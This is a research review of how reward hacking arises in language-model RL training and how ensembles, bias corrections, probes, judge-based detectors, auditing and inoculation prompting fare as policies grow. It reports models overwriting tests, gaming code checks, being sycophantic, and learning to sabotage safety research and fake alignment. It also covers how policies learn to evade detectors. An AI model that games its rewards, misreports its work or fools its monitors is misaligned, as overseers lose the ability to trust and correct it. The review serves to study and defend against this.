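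Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent all reward hacking. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused a formulaic answer format. All members of an ensemble rewarded these habits, so combining their scores did not prevent them. In the summarisation experiments, the policy had 770M parameters, at most 3.5 times as many as a reward model. This study did not compare policy sizes either.

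Differences in data may explain part of the gap between the two studies' results. Human labellers have biases, such as a preference for confident or well-formatted answers, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn these biases. The gold-model design can't detect these errors, so it makes ensembles look better than they would perform in practice.

### What averaging can't remove

If k reward models have errors of equal variance, and any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a variance equal to

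ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

times that of a single member. With ρ = 0.6 and five members, this is 0.68, so averaging removes about a third of the error variance. Twenty members would leave 0.62, and no number of members could bring it below 0.6. Reducing the correlation helps more. Five members with ρ = 0.2 leave only 0.36, which is why it can be worth the expense of pretraining the members separately.

With more optimisation, the policy increasingly favours errors that the ensemble members share, because these earn more reward. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the starting policy. All five members overrate the first by 2 points, but only one overrates the second by 2 points. Averaging inflates their rewards by 2 and 0.4 points. Under the earlier formula for the best policy with a KL penalty of λ, the first response becomes e^(1.6/λ) times as likely as the second, which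 is about 5 times with λ = 1, 25 times with λ = 0.5 and 600 times with λ = 0.25.

Taking the worst score raises the ratio to e^(2/λ), or about 3,000 with λ = 0.25, because the second response then gains nothing from a single member's error. The rule protects against individual errors, so the remaining reward hacking comes from errors that all the members share.

A stronger policy could also raise ρ itself, because the correlation depends on which responses the members score. If a small policy makes clumsy errors, some members may penalize them and others may not. Every member might miss a larger policy's subtler errors, so the same ensemble could be much less diverse when scoring them.

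### Search limits and hidden agreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, published in August, prove how this arithmetic limits the damage from best-of-n. Let v be the variance of the ensemble's average error. If a developer uses the average score for best-of-n, the expected amount by which it overstates the chosen response's quality is at most

√(2v log n),

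apart from any constant error that applies to every response to the prompt. The expected loss of quality, compared with choosing the best of the n responses, is at most twice this amount.

For a single reward model with an error variance of 1, the limit at 1,000 samples is 3.7 points. Averaging five members with ρ = 0.6 lowers it to 3.1. But the five-member limit reaches 3.7 at about 26,000 samples, and even an infinitely large ensemble with the same ρ reaches it at 100,000. Averaging therefore lets a developer draw more samples before reaching the same worst-case error, but that error keeps growing with more samples.

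The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with the stated variance, and that the responses come from a fixed source. It also covers searches that adapt to earlier scores, if large errors stay as rare given everything the search has found so far. Reinforcement learning can break this condition because each update makes overrated responses more likely. Afrin and Shihab say their guarantee does not cover policies that break the condition, so it can't certify an ordinary RLHF run.

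They also prove that an ensemble's scores can't reveal its shared errors. If a response is 2 points worse than supposed, and every member overrates it by 2 points more, the scores stay the same, so no calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish it from a better response. In the five-member example, the expected variance between members' scores is 0.32, which is exactly the part of the error that averaging has already removed. A disagreement penalty can discourage unusual responses, but tuning it more carefully will not make it detect errors that all the members share.

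Detecting errors shared by the whole ensemble requires outside evidence, such as an answer key. An outside judge can help, but its random errors will look like shared errors. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside judges can correct for this, but only if the judges' errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's.

In one of their experiments, averaging four judges' scores left as much variance in the error as averaging about 1.5 independent judges would. This corresponds to a correlation between the judges' errors (ρ) of about 0.56, close to the value in the example. They measured the errors against a single outside judge, so the true correlation may have been lower.

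In another experiment, a 360M model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges were used to choose among them. Only about 3% of the answers were correct, but roughly two in five problems had at least one correct answer. Together, the five judges chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. Averaging their scores led to a correct choice on 12 problems, while the worst-score rule and the disagreement penalty each led to 13, so the test gives little reason to prefer either over averaging. The largest model that wrote responses in any of their experiments had 1.5B parameters, and they did not measure how the benefit changes with policy size.

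### Ensembles with policies from 1B to 3B

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a policy-size comparison. It compares a single reward model with a three-member ensemble with a disagreement penalty. The table shows how often a gold evaluator preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

| Task | Policy | Before training | Single reward model | Ensemble |
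|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

Whether the ensemble helped depended on the task, with no clear trend by policy size. On summaries, it did worse than the single reward model at every size. On general instructions, training with a single reward model left both policies worse than before, and the ensemble prevented most or all of this damage.

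The ensemble's members were smaller than the single reward model, which had as many parameters as the policy. This size difference probably doesn't explain the worst result, because the 1B policy's score was still only 5.9% when each member had 1B parameters. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of policy size, because Ono and colleagues used a different gold evaluator for the two larger policies and tuned them less thoroughly, and the larger ensemble runs had only one seed. No policy had more than three times as many parameters as a member of its ensemble.

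### Training a steadier reward model

Reward models in an ensemble can share a bias, so developers also try to remove biases from individual models. Correcting for length alone had mixed results in the direct alignment experiments. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked for a more general correction. They trained reward models on responses from 17 language models and tested them on responses from four others. An ordinary reward model's rank correlation with the gold evaluator fell from 0.705 to 0.587 on responses from the unfamiliar models. A developer who keeps a reward model but replaces the policy could see a similar drop.

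The researchers attributed the problem to the reward model's hidden state, the list of numbers from which its last layer calculates the score. During training, the overall size of these numbers came to vary widely between responses. To counter this, they added a penalty to the loss equal to a small constant times the square of the average reward in each training batch. The penalty improved agreement with the gold evaluator on both familiar and unfamiliar responses, and larger reward models within each model family benefited more.

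It is less clear why the penalty worked. Hong and colleagues describe it as restraining extreme scores, but their formula depends only on the batch average, so two scores of +10 and −10 cancel and incur no penalty. The hidden states did become more uniform in size, as intended, but their explanation does not account for this.

The gold score of a 1.5B policy stopped improving halfway through training against an ordinary 3B reward model, but kept rising with the modified reward model. In a second experiment with 8B reward models, the modified one raised the policy's AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 7% and made its responses 40% shorter.

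On a benchmark of reward models, the correction's strongest penalty raised accuracy on pairs with subtle differences from 47.8% to 55.7%, but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy barely changed. The gain could matter more than the loss for a strong policy, whose responses to a prompt may differ only subtly, but the experiment can't confirm this because the policy never had more than half as many parameters as the reward model.

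The benefit of keeping scores near zero may also depend on the reward model. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a similar penalty on a reward model for images and text and left it out of the default training recipe. *reWordBench* (2025) instead trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores. A language-model judge preferred outputs obtained with these reward models to those obtained with an ordinary one.

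### Editing out known tricks

A developer who knows how a reward model fails can try to remove that weakness directly. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and one that uses a trick to seem good. The tricks fall into 13 categories, including citing false authority, removing necessary caveats and answering a different question. In the legal and compliance examples, the two responses have nearly the same length and structure, so a reward model can't choose correctly just by preferring shorter answers.

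*HARVE* tested eight reward models with 0.6B to 20B parameters. The 20B model preferred the good response in 79.9% of test pairs, compared with 82.8% for a 3B model and 84.1% for an 8B model. The paper describes the 20B model as worse than these two in most categories, but its detailed results show it behind each of them in only 5 of 13. The 20B model did particularly badly when the bad response answered a different question. Size helped within its own family, where the 1.8B version scored 70.0%.

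Their repair relies on the linear last layer of these reward models, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and sums the results to get the score. For each category to be repaired, the method finds pairs in which the reward model scores the bad response higher, then averages the change in hidden state from the good response to the bad one. This average is a direction that the reward model mistakenly rewards, so the method subtracts the part of the weights that points in that direction.

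In a simplified case, the reward might be a weighted sum of two numbers, accuracy with a weight of 2 and false authority with a weight of 1. A response that adds 3 units of false authority then gains 3 points. Changing the second weight to 0 removes the gain. The researchers found that overcorrecting slightly worked better. In this example, that would mean a weight of about −0.25, which would make the same response lose 0.75 points.

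The edit targeted three or four weak categories in each reward model and raised accuracy on them by 15 to 36 percentage points. For the 20B model, accuracy on them rose from 73.2% to 88.4%. In the other categories, accuracy rose for five reward models and fell for three, by at most 1.9 points. The edit therefore worked on both large and small reward models, at least on a fixed set of tricks.

But Liu, Bo and colleagues did not train a policy against the edited reward models, so they did not test any policy-to-reward-model ratio. The edit blocks only a few directions, so training would reward a policy for finding others, and a stronger policy might find more of them.

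### Discounting fragile scores

Ono and colleagues proposed a fix that leaves the reward model unchanged. Their training algorithm samples several responses to a prompt, then reinforces those that score above the group's average and discourages the rest. If the reward model wrongly scores a bad response above the average, training makes that response more likely. The method calculates how much the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to change for each response's score to cross the average. It gives less weight to responses that need only a small change, and reverses the update for those that need the least.

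On summaries, the mitigation raised the Pythia 1B policy's win rate from 21.0% to 60.0%, and the 2.8B policy's from 63.6% to 72.0%. A 6.9B policy trained against a 1B reward model improved only from 87.3% to 89.0%, in a single run. The mitigation seems to become less necessary as the policy grows, even when the policy is much larger than its reward model.

The change of gold evaluator doesn't fully explain the shrinking benefit. When GPT-4.1 Nano, the evaluator for the larger policies, was used at 1B, the difference was even bigger, with win rates of 28.6% and 78.5%. But GPT-4.1 Nano had also labelled the comparisons for the larger policies' reward models, while a different evaluator had labelled those for the 1B policy's reward model, so the 6.9B policy's reward model may have had fewer errors to exploit. Model family also mattered, since the method made almost no difference to Qwen summaries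 at either 1.5B or 3B.

### Size ratios and policy strength

The table gives the largest ratio of policy size to reward model size in each experiment that trained or searched with a policy and reported both sizes. For ensembles, the reward model size is the size of one member.

| Method | Policy | Reward model | Ratio | Did policy size vary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, Coste and colleagues | 1.4B | 7M | 200:1 | No |
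| Ensemble, Eisenstein and colleagues | 770M | 220M | 3.5:1 | No |
| Ensemble, Ono and colleagues | 1.5B | 0.5B | 3:1 | Yes, along with the evaluator and tuning |
| Discounting fragile scores, Ono and colleagues | 6.9B | 1B | 6.9:1 | Yes, along with the evaluator and tuning |
| Batch penalty, Hong and colleagues | 1.5B | 3B | 0.5:1 | No |

The policy in the 200:1 result was large only relative to a tiny reward model, so the result is less reassuring than it seems. A 7M reward model makes crude errors that a 1.4B policy can exploit, but many of those errors may differ between random seeds, and an ensemble helps most with errors its members don't share. A frontier policy trained against an ensemble of 70B judges might have a much smaller size ratio but make subtler errors, which the judges could all miss because they learned from similar text and human preferences.

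## Can a weaker detector keep a stronger policy from reward hacking?

Ensembles and bias corrections try to improve the score. Developers can also leave the score alone and add a detector that flags suspected reward hacking during training, then penalise or discard the flagged responses. The detector may be a language model that reads each response, or a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Lie detectors can also help earlier, when developers label preference data. A larger policy may write hacks that a detector misses, but it may also have less to gain from hacking.

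### When hacking pays

Suppose a hack earns 1 if the detector misses it and −p if the detector catches it. If the detector catches a share r of hacks, a hack earns on average

(1 − r) − rp = 1 − r(1 + p).

An honest attempt succeeds with probability q, earning 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Hacking has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt if 1 − r(1 + p) is greater than q.

With p = 1 and r = 0.9, the average reward for a hack is −0.8, so even a policy that never succeeds honestly does better by not hacking. If r falls to 0.4, the average rises to 0.2, and any policy with an honest success rate below 20% gets more reward by hacking.

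A stronger policy may lower r and also raise q. Suppose r falls to 0.4 for a larger policy that solves half of its problems honestly. Its expected reward is still lower from hacking (0.2) than from honest attempts (0.5). On harder problems, where the same policy succeeds honestly only 10% of the time, hacking has the higher expected reward. We therefore can't use this calculation to predict whether detection works better or worse as policies grow. Researchers have to measure r and q at each size, on the tasks they use for training.

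A larger penalty can make up for a low r, but only if the detector rarely flags honest work. Suppose it flags a share f of honest attempts, and each flag costs 1 + p. Hacking then pays if

(r − f)(1 + p) < 1 − q.

With r = 0.4 and q = 0.1, a penalty of p = 1.25 is enough to remove the incentive to hack when there are no false alarms. With a false alarm rate of f = 0.3, p has to reach 8. If the detector flags honest work as often as hacks, no penalty is large enough.

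Discarding flagged responses has a weaker effect than penalising them, because the policy receives no penalty for a caught hack and still gets the full reward for a missed one. Discarding slows the learning of hacks but does not train the policy to avoid them.

### A 4B policy with loopholes in its reward

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) introduces two environments in which Qwen3-4B learns to hack. In one, the policy writes code and can overwrite the tests. In the other, it answers medical questions and earns partial reward for sycophancy. The paper compares penalties for detected hacks, negative rewards for them, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt encourages hacking. The best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking.

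In the longer write-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report less favourable results for simple detectors. They added a biography-writing environment and ran each experiment with ten random seeds. In the coding environment, the policy earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. It could solve about 20% of the problems before training. Without a detector, the policy learned to hack in every run.

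To study accuracy on its own, the researchers simulated detectors by taking the true labels and reversing some at random. The penalty was 3 points, so a caught hack kept only the 0.5 points for compiling. By the time hacking took off, the policy was solving about 35% of problems honestly. With a 90% accurate detector, the average rewards were

hack: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

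Honest work therefore earned more reward. With 70% accuracy, however, the same arithmetic gives 1.4 for a hack and 0.65 for an honest attempt. As this arithmetic predicts, more accurate simulated detectors led to less hacking.

The real detectors were a probe, trained on other kinds of dishonest response, and a judge, Qwen3 235B. The policy still hacked in most runs that used either one as a penalty. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones that were equally or more accurate before training. The simulated detectors' errors were random, so the policy had no pattern to learn, whereas training against a real detector can teach the policy to satisfy it.

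A detector's r can therefore be much higher before training than during it. In advance tests for the biography environment, one version of the probe caught 68% of hacks and wrongly flagged 32% of other responses. It then caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training. If its false alarm rate stayed the same, r − f was about zero, so no penalty could have worked. The researchers discarded flagged responses instead of penalizing them, and hacking fell by only 9 percentage points.

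Two judges in the coding environment also performed similarly when tested before the policy was trained. Qwen3 235B and the 754B GLM 5.1 each caught about 67% of hacks, with false alarm rates of about 4%. But after training with GLM, the more capable judge, the policy solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% after training with Qwen.

Penalty size mattered roughly as the calculation suggests. Wong and colleagues found that a penalty of half the correctness reward did not reduce hacking. Raising the penalty to twice that reward suppressed hacking more, but when they also scaled it by the detector's score, 40% of runs ended up giving almost only wrong answers. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also found, on a different task, that larger penalties worked better than smaller ones.

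The researchers also raised q by training on easier problems. The policy could initially solve 49% of these, and without a detector, the share of runs that hacked fell from 100% to 60%. Hacking also appeared about 70 steps later on average. A larger policy would presumably also benefit from training on the same problems, but developers tend to give stronger policies harder problems, which lowers q again.

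Finally, the researchers combined easier problems, a lower threshold for flagging and a more capable judge. In the medical environment, this lowered the sycophancy rate by 23.2 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, where the reward gave too much weight to the number of facts, it lowered the hacking rate by 86.2 points. The share of true claims there rose from 11% to 32%, compared with 49% under a better-balanced reward.

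These judges had at least 59 times as many parameters as the policy, so the results don't show how well a smaller detector would work against a large policy.

### Detectors that read the policy's activations

A probe may have very few parameters, but it uses the computation of the model whose activations it reads. If that model is the policy, the probe could get better information as the policy grows.

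In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-8B as it wrote and revised code. They labelled failed attempts to cheat as cheating too, so that the probes would also learn from them. When they used a probe as a strong penalty, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The probe also remained accurate as the policy changed during training.

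The experiment used prompts that invited cheating, because the 8B model rarely cheated without them. A probe trained on one model's activations generally won't work on another's, so the developer has to train a new one for each policy.

The training examples probably explain much of the difference from the probe that failed in the coding environment. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks that used the same loophole, it suppressed hacking too. A developer can collect such examples only after seeing the hack. If a larger policy finds a new loophole, examples from a smaller policy may not help.

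*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) also takes its warning signal from internal activations, and reports large reductions in hacking for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. It found that scaling down a suspicious response's effect on training worked better than subtracting a fixed amount. Scaling has the most effect on hacks that earn high rewards, which training would otherwise reinforce.

### Training the detector against a hacker

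A developer can train a second policy to look for reward hacks instead of waiting for them to appear. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) calls this policy the Hacker and the detector the Auditor. The Hacker earns reward for scoring highly with a frozen reward model and for evading detection by the Auditor. The Auditor uses the reward model's activations to estimate the probability A that a response is genuine.

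The Auditor learns to recognize genuine responses from examples that people preferred. Choosing examples of exploits is harder, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are actually good. As exploits, the researchers select responses that score higher than the preferred response but shift the reward model's activations in a different direction from the one that separates preferred and rejected responses.

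They then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy, multiplying each reward by A^γ. In a test on high-scoring responses, A averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, responses with these values keep 79% and 4% of their reward. (The rule makes sense only for positive scores, since shrinking a score of −2 towards zero would reward the exploit.)

The table shows results for an 8B Llama policy.

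| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | No mitigation | Ensemble | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Response length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 219 | 184 | 157 |
| Rate of gaming code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The policy trained with the Auditor was almost as helpful as the unmitigated one (78.6 against 79.2) and slightly better at coding. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses helped less than using the Auditor, so the benefit didn't come only from examples of exploits. Results were similar for two 7B policies.

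Protection transferred unevenly between domains, so a developer who audits one domain can't assume that the others are safe. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut response length from 347 to 178 tokens, close to the 162 achieved by one trained on length. But it reduced the gaming of code tests only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an Auditor trained on code reduced it to 19.6%. Hacking also transferred, as training a Hacker only to game code tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%.

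The Auditor needed about 25 million parameters to detect excessive length, 35 million for sycophancy and 50 million for code gaming. That is between 1/320 and 1/140 of the policy's size, though the Auditor also relied on the reward model's activations. Subtler exploits therefore seem to need a larger Auditor. A larger policy might produce subtler exploits, but Beigi and colleagues did not vary policy size to test this.

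The Hacker also started from the same model as the policy that the Auditor later supervised. A developer could save compute by training the Auditor against a small Hacker, then using the Auditor on a much larger policy. That policy might find flaws that the Hacker never did, and the frozen Auditor would not have been trained on examples of them.

### When updates favour hacks over correct answers

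The incentive calculation compares average rewards, but hacks can spread even when they earn the same reward as correct answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive the conditions for this in reinforcement learning with an automatic verifier. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, which they call hacks.

Let a be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and h the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The share of correct responses is then a(1 − h). If a rises from 50% to 60% while h rises from 30% to 50%, reward goes up, but the share of correct responses falls from 35% to 30%.

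Whether h rises depends on how correct responses, hacks and rejected responses are related in the policy's weights. Let C, H and N be the directions in which changing the weights most increases the log probability of each group, in that order. In an idealised version of training with exact, continuous updates, the hacked share grows exactly when

(H − C) · (C − N) + h‖H − C‖² > 0.

The term with h, the hack bias, is never negative. It grows as hacks become a larger share of accepted responses, because they then contribute more to each update. The other term, leakage, is positive if changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. If leakage is negative and large enough to outweigh the hack bias, the hacked share shrinks.

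In the simplest case, the policy has one possible response of each kind and can adjust their probabilities separately. The hacked share then grows if the hack is more likely than the correct response. In a more complex simulation, correctness fell throughout training when hacks initially made up half of the accepted responses. Correctness rose and then fell when hacks started at 30%, and rose throughout when they started at 10%.

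A larger policy could therefore do better with the same imperfect verifier if it starts with more correct responses and few hacks, but it could do worse if the verifier is more likely to pass its errors. The condition applies only to the current policy. All three directions change during training, so meeting the condition at the start doesn't guarantee a good result.

Moya and colleagues also prove a limit on detection, similar to the one for ensembles. If the verifier accepts a response, the training records are the same whether the response is correct or a hack, so a detector that uses only those records can't distinguish the two. A useful detector needs information about correctness that the verifier lacks, such as the results of hidden tests. A detector much less capable than the policy could still have such information.

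Their own mitigation uses audits that show whether selected accepted responses are correct. It finds the weight change that would make the audited hacks less likely, then removes the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate. Acceptance can then keep rising as before, and any probability taken from hacks goes to correct responses. The researchers call this selective control. It works only if the correction is stronger than the pressure towards hacks and the audited hacks are representative enough of the other hacks.

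They tested it on Qwen2-0.5B with a task of replacing a sequence of digits. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When every accepted response was audited during training, 97.2% of test responses were correct, and when a random quarter were audited, 95.2% were.

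Auditing a quarter may be practical, but the audits in this experiment were always right. A digit sequence is easy to audit, however large the policy. If a stronger policy writes long proofs or large programs, the auditor may miss the same errors as the verifier, and the correction would leave them in place.

### Which gaps have researchers tested?

| Study | Policy | Source of detection | Size or quality of the detector |
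|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 4B | Language-model judges | 235B to 1 trillion parameters, or 59 to 250 times the policy's size |
| Wong and colleagues | 4B | Probe on the policy's activations | Small, but uses the policy's own computation |
| Jiang and colleagues | 8B | Probe on the policy's activations | Small, but uses the policy's own computation |
| *From Rebound to Remedy* | Includes 4B and 8B | Signal from internal activations | No separate judge |
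| Beigi and colleagues | 7B to 8B | Classifier on the reward model's activations | 25M to 50M parameters, plus the reward model |
| Moya and colleagues | 0.5B | Audits of accepted responses | Always correct |

None of these experiments used a separate judge clearly less capable than the policy. A developer training its most capable model faces that situation, because it has no stronger model to use as the judge. The 8B results are encouraging for probes, but a developer would still need labelled examples of a larger policy's hacks to know how many the probe missed.

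## Which training interventions faded or reversed on larger models?

Developers can change what a model learns from a reward, without changing the reward or using a detector to catch hacks, by altering the training prompts or adding a training stage before or after. Much of this work targets emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, a policy that learns to cheat on coding tests might go on to sabotage safety research.

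When researchers tried several of these interventions on larger models, one made reward hacking worse and others worked only at some sizes. In most cases, the training recipe or the tests changed along with the model's size.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers when a question is reworded or repeated. The training data is easy to obtain because it consists of the model's own answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested how this training affects bad behaviors a model already has.

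They first fine-tuned open models of 7B to 70B parameters to misbehave in one of four ways: reward hacking, emergent misalignment, sycophancy, or reliance on a misleading correlation in the data. They trained the reward-hacking models on written examples, not with reinforcement learning. They then applied one of seven consistency methods and measured the misbehaviour again.

Five of the methods generate new answers for the model to train on. For example, one samples three answers and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest per-token probability, and another has the model draft an answer and then improve it. The remaining two methods train the model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue, by matching either its outputs or its internal activations.

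The table shows the results for the five methods that generate answers.

| Behaviour | Runs that reduced it, 7B to 20B | Runs that reduced it, 70B | Average change at 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 58% | 0% | +23.0 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 61% | 100% | −22.2 points |
| Misleading correlation | 46% | 90% | −25.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 24% | 40% | +8.2 points |

The methods did worse at 70B on only one behaviour, reward hacking. They became more reliable against emergent misalignment, so a developer can't assume that an intervention that improves with scale on one problem will also improve on another.

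Each 70B result comes from only ten runs, which applied the five methods to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B with a single random seed. If each run had an independent 42% chance of failing to reduce reward hacking, as at the smaller sizes, all ten would fail about once in 6,000 attempts. But the runs were not independent, because five started from each model. If the five runs from each model tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively two results, and both would be failures about 18% of the time.

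Model family doesn't explain the difference, since the same five methods lowered reward hacking by an average of 16.0 and 14.9 points on the two 8B Llama 3.1 models. Training settings could explain it. Africa and Mani used a lower learning rate and more passes through the data at 70B, which may have ingrained the hacks more firmly.

The models may also have started from different rates of hacking. About 90% of the candidate answers written by the instruction-tuned models were hacks at 8B, but only about half were at 70B. If the starting rates were similar, hacking had little room to increase at 8B but could rise or fall at 70B.

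The two methods that match outputs or activations were the most effective on smaller models, where they reduced reward hacking in 39 of 40 runs. Africa and Mani did not run them at 70B, so it is unknown whether their effects would also reverse at that size.

### When selecting the best answer selects for hacks

Some of these methods sample several answers and train on the one with the highest score, as best-of-n does. Africa and Mani prove a condition under which this increases misbehaviour. Let

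η(s) = the probability that an answer with score s misbehaves.

If η never falls as s rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to misbehave as a random one, and drawing more candidates never lowers that likelihood. Both results reverse if η never rises with s.

The proof uses the fact that the highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score. Suppose half of all answers score high and half score low, and that 40% of the high-scoring answers and 20% of the low-scoring ones are hacks. A random answer is then a hack 30% of the time. The best of three random answers is a high-scoring one unless all three score low, which happens one time in eight, so it is a hack 37.5% of the time. If the two hacking rates were swapped, it would be a hack 22.5% of the time.

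This suggests how the intervention could reverse with scale. If a small model's hacks are clumsy and score badly, selection removes them, but a larger model's hacks might be polished enough to score well. A developer could check for this before training by sampling answers from the larger model and measuring η.

But the measurements give little support to this explanation. Most of the curves were nearly flat. In one test of the instruction-tuned 70B model, between 47% and 56% of answers were hacks at every score level, so selection could change the share of hacks in the training data by at most 9 points. Hacking rose by an average of 23 points after training. On an 8B model, training on a single unselected answer also worked about as well as choosing among several.

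Africa and Mani therefore think that most of the effect comes from training on the model's own answers, which differ in overall style and content from the original misbehaving examples. When they trained 7B to 9B models on one answer per prompt, without selecting among answers, reward hacking fell in 70% of runs. They did not repeat this comparison at 70B, where it could have shown whether self-training alone causes the reversal.

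They also suggest that larger models hack more coherently, so their hacks survive a procedure that removes erratic behaviour. As evidence, they found that the training answers from 8B and 70B models differed about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy. This fits with hacks being more varied than sycophancy, but it doesn't show that a 70B model's hacks are more coherent than an 8B model's.

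### Telling the model that hacking is allowed

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompt that permits the bad behaviour, and the developer removes this instruction before deployment. A policy that cheats when it should solve the problem honestly may learn to be deceptive more generally. If the prompt permits cheating, the policy is still following instructions when it cheats. The method aims to prevent wider misalignment, but it doesn't stop the policy from learning to hack and may even speed this up.

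The best-known test of inoculation prompting is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), policies that learned to hack Anthropic's coding environments also sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. Inoculation prompting was the most reliable mitigation against this behavior. The experiment used Anthropic's own models and training environments, so outside researchers could not repeat it at other model sizes.

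In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), also at the UK AI Security Institute, rebuilt the experiment with open models, using Olmo at 7B and 32B and GPT-OSS at 20B and 120B. The policies wrote code in an environment with three planted loopholes, such as exiting the program before the tests could fail. The researchers described the loopholes in some policies' prompts, and first trained other policies on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them.

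With descriptions in the prompt, all four models learned to hack in most settings, but the misalignment that followed was weak and inconsistent. The most misaligned 32B Olmo run reached a misalignment rate of 6.4%, the 7B runs reached about 4%, and the 120B model showed almost no increase. With documents instead, the 7B Olmo runs were more misaligned than the 32B runs, with average rates of 12.8% and 10.0% compared with 6.3% and 5.7%. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack from the documents alone.

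These low rates make it hard to test any mitigation, because the untreated policies have little misalignment to remove. Golechha and colleagues tried inoculation prompting only on the 7B Olmo model, with one run for each of six prompt variants. The prompt that asked the model to hack led to the most misalignment on average, the opposite of Anthropic's result. But the error bars were wide, and much of the misalignment came from a single test, in which the model could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The experiment is too weak to show that inoculation prompting fails on small models.

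Jose and Stastny got a clearer result with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with tests that an honest solution would fail, like those in *ImpossibleBench*, and did five runs per condition. Without a mitigation, misalignment rose as the policy learned to hack. When the prompt added that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the trained policies were about as well behaved as ones that had never learned to hack.

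Inoculation prompting worked at 70B and gave an unclear result at 7B, but the two experiments also differed in model family, coding problems and misalignment tests. The 70B policies also became misaligned more reliably without the mitigation, so it had more misalignment to prevent. No experiment has tested the same inoculation prompt on several sizes of one model family in the same hackable environment.

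The best inoculation prompt may depend on the model. *Inoculation Adapters*, a 2026 paper, reports that many inoculation prompts failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests. It also cites earlier evidence that prompts inoculate better when they bring out the behaviour more strongly. If a larger model refuses more firmly, a prompt that worked on a smaller one might have less effect.

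### Putting the permission into earlier training

An inoculation prompt has to be short, and the developer has to add it throughout the risky part of training. Some researchers have instead tried putting its message into midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant.

Jose and Stastny trained their 70B model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. This changed the model's stated opinions as intended. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged in a debate, and judged its own hacks more leniently.

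Reinforcement learning then made it more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. On a score that averages ten measures of misalignment, the four runs with the documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them ended between 0.25 and 0.36. The documents had already made the model somewhat more misaligned before reinforcement learning, but that increase came from one test, and most of the final difference remained when the researchers left that test out.

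The researchers think the model had already learned from pretraining to associate reward hacking with bad character, and that the documents couldn't override this. In another experiment, they used documents to link reward hacking with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, a link the original model didn't have. After learning to hack, that model gave more answers that reflected this preference. The inoculation documents contained about 200 million tokens, far fewer than pretraining, so using more might work better. The experiment used only one model size, so it can't show whether the failure depends on scale.

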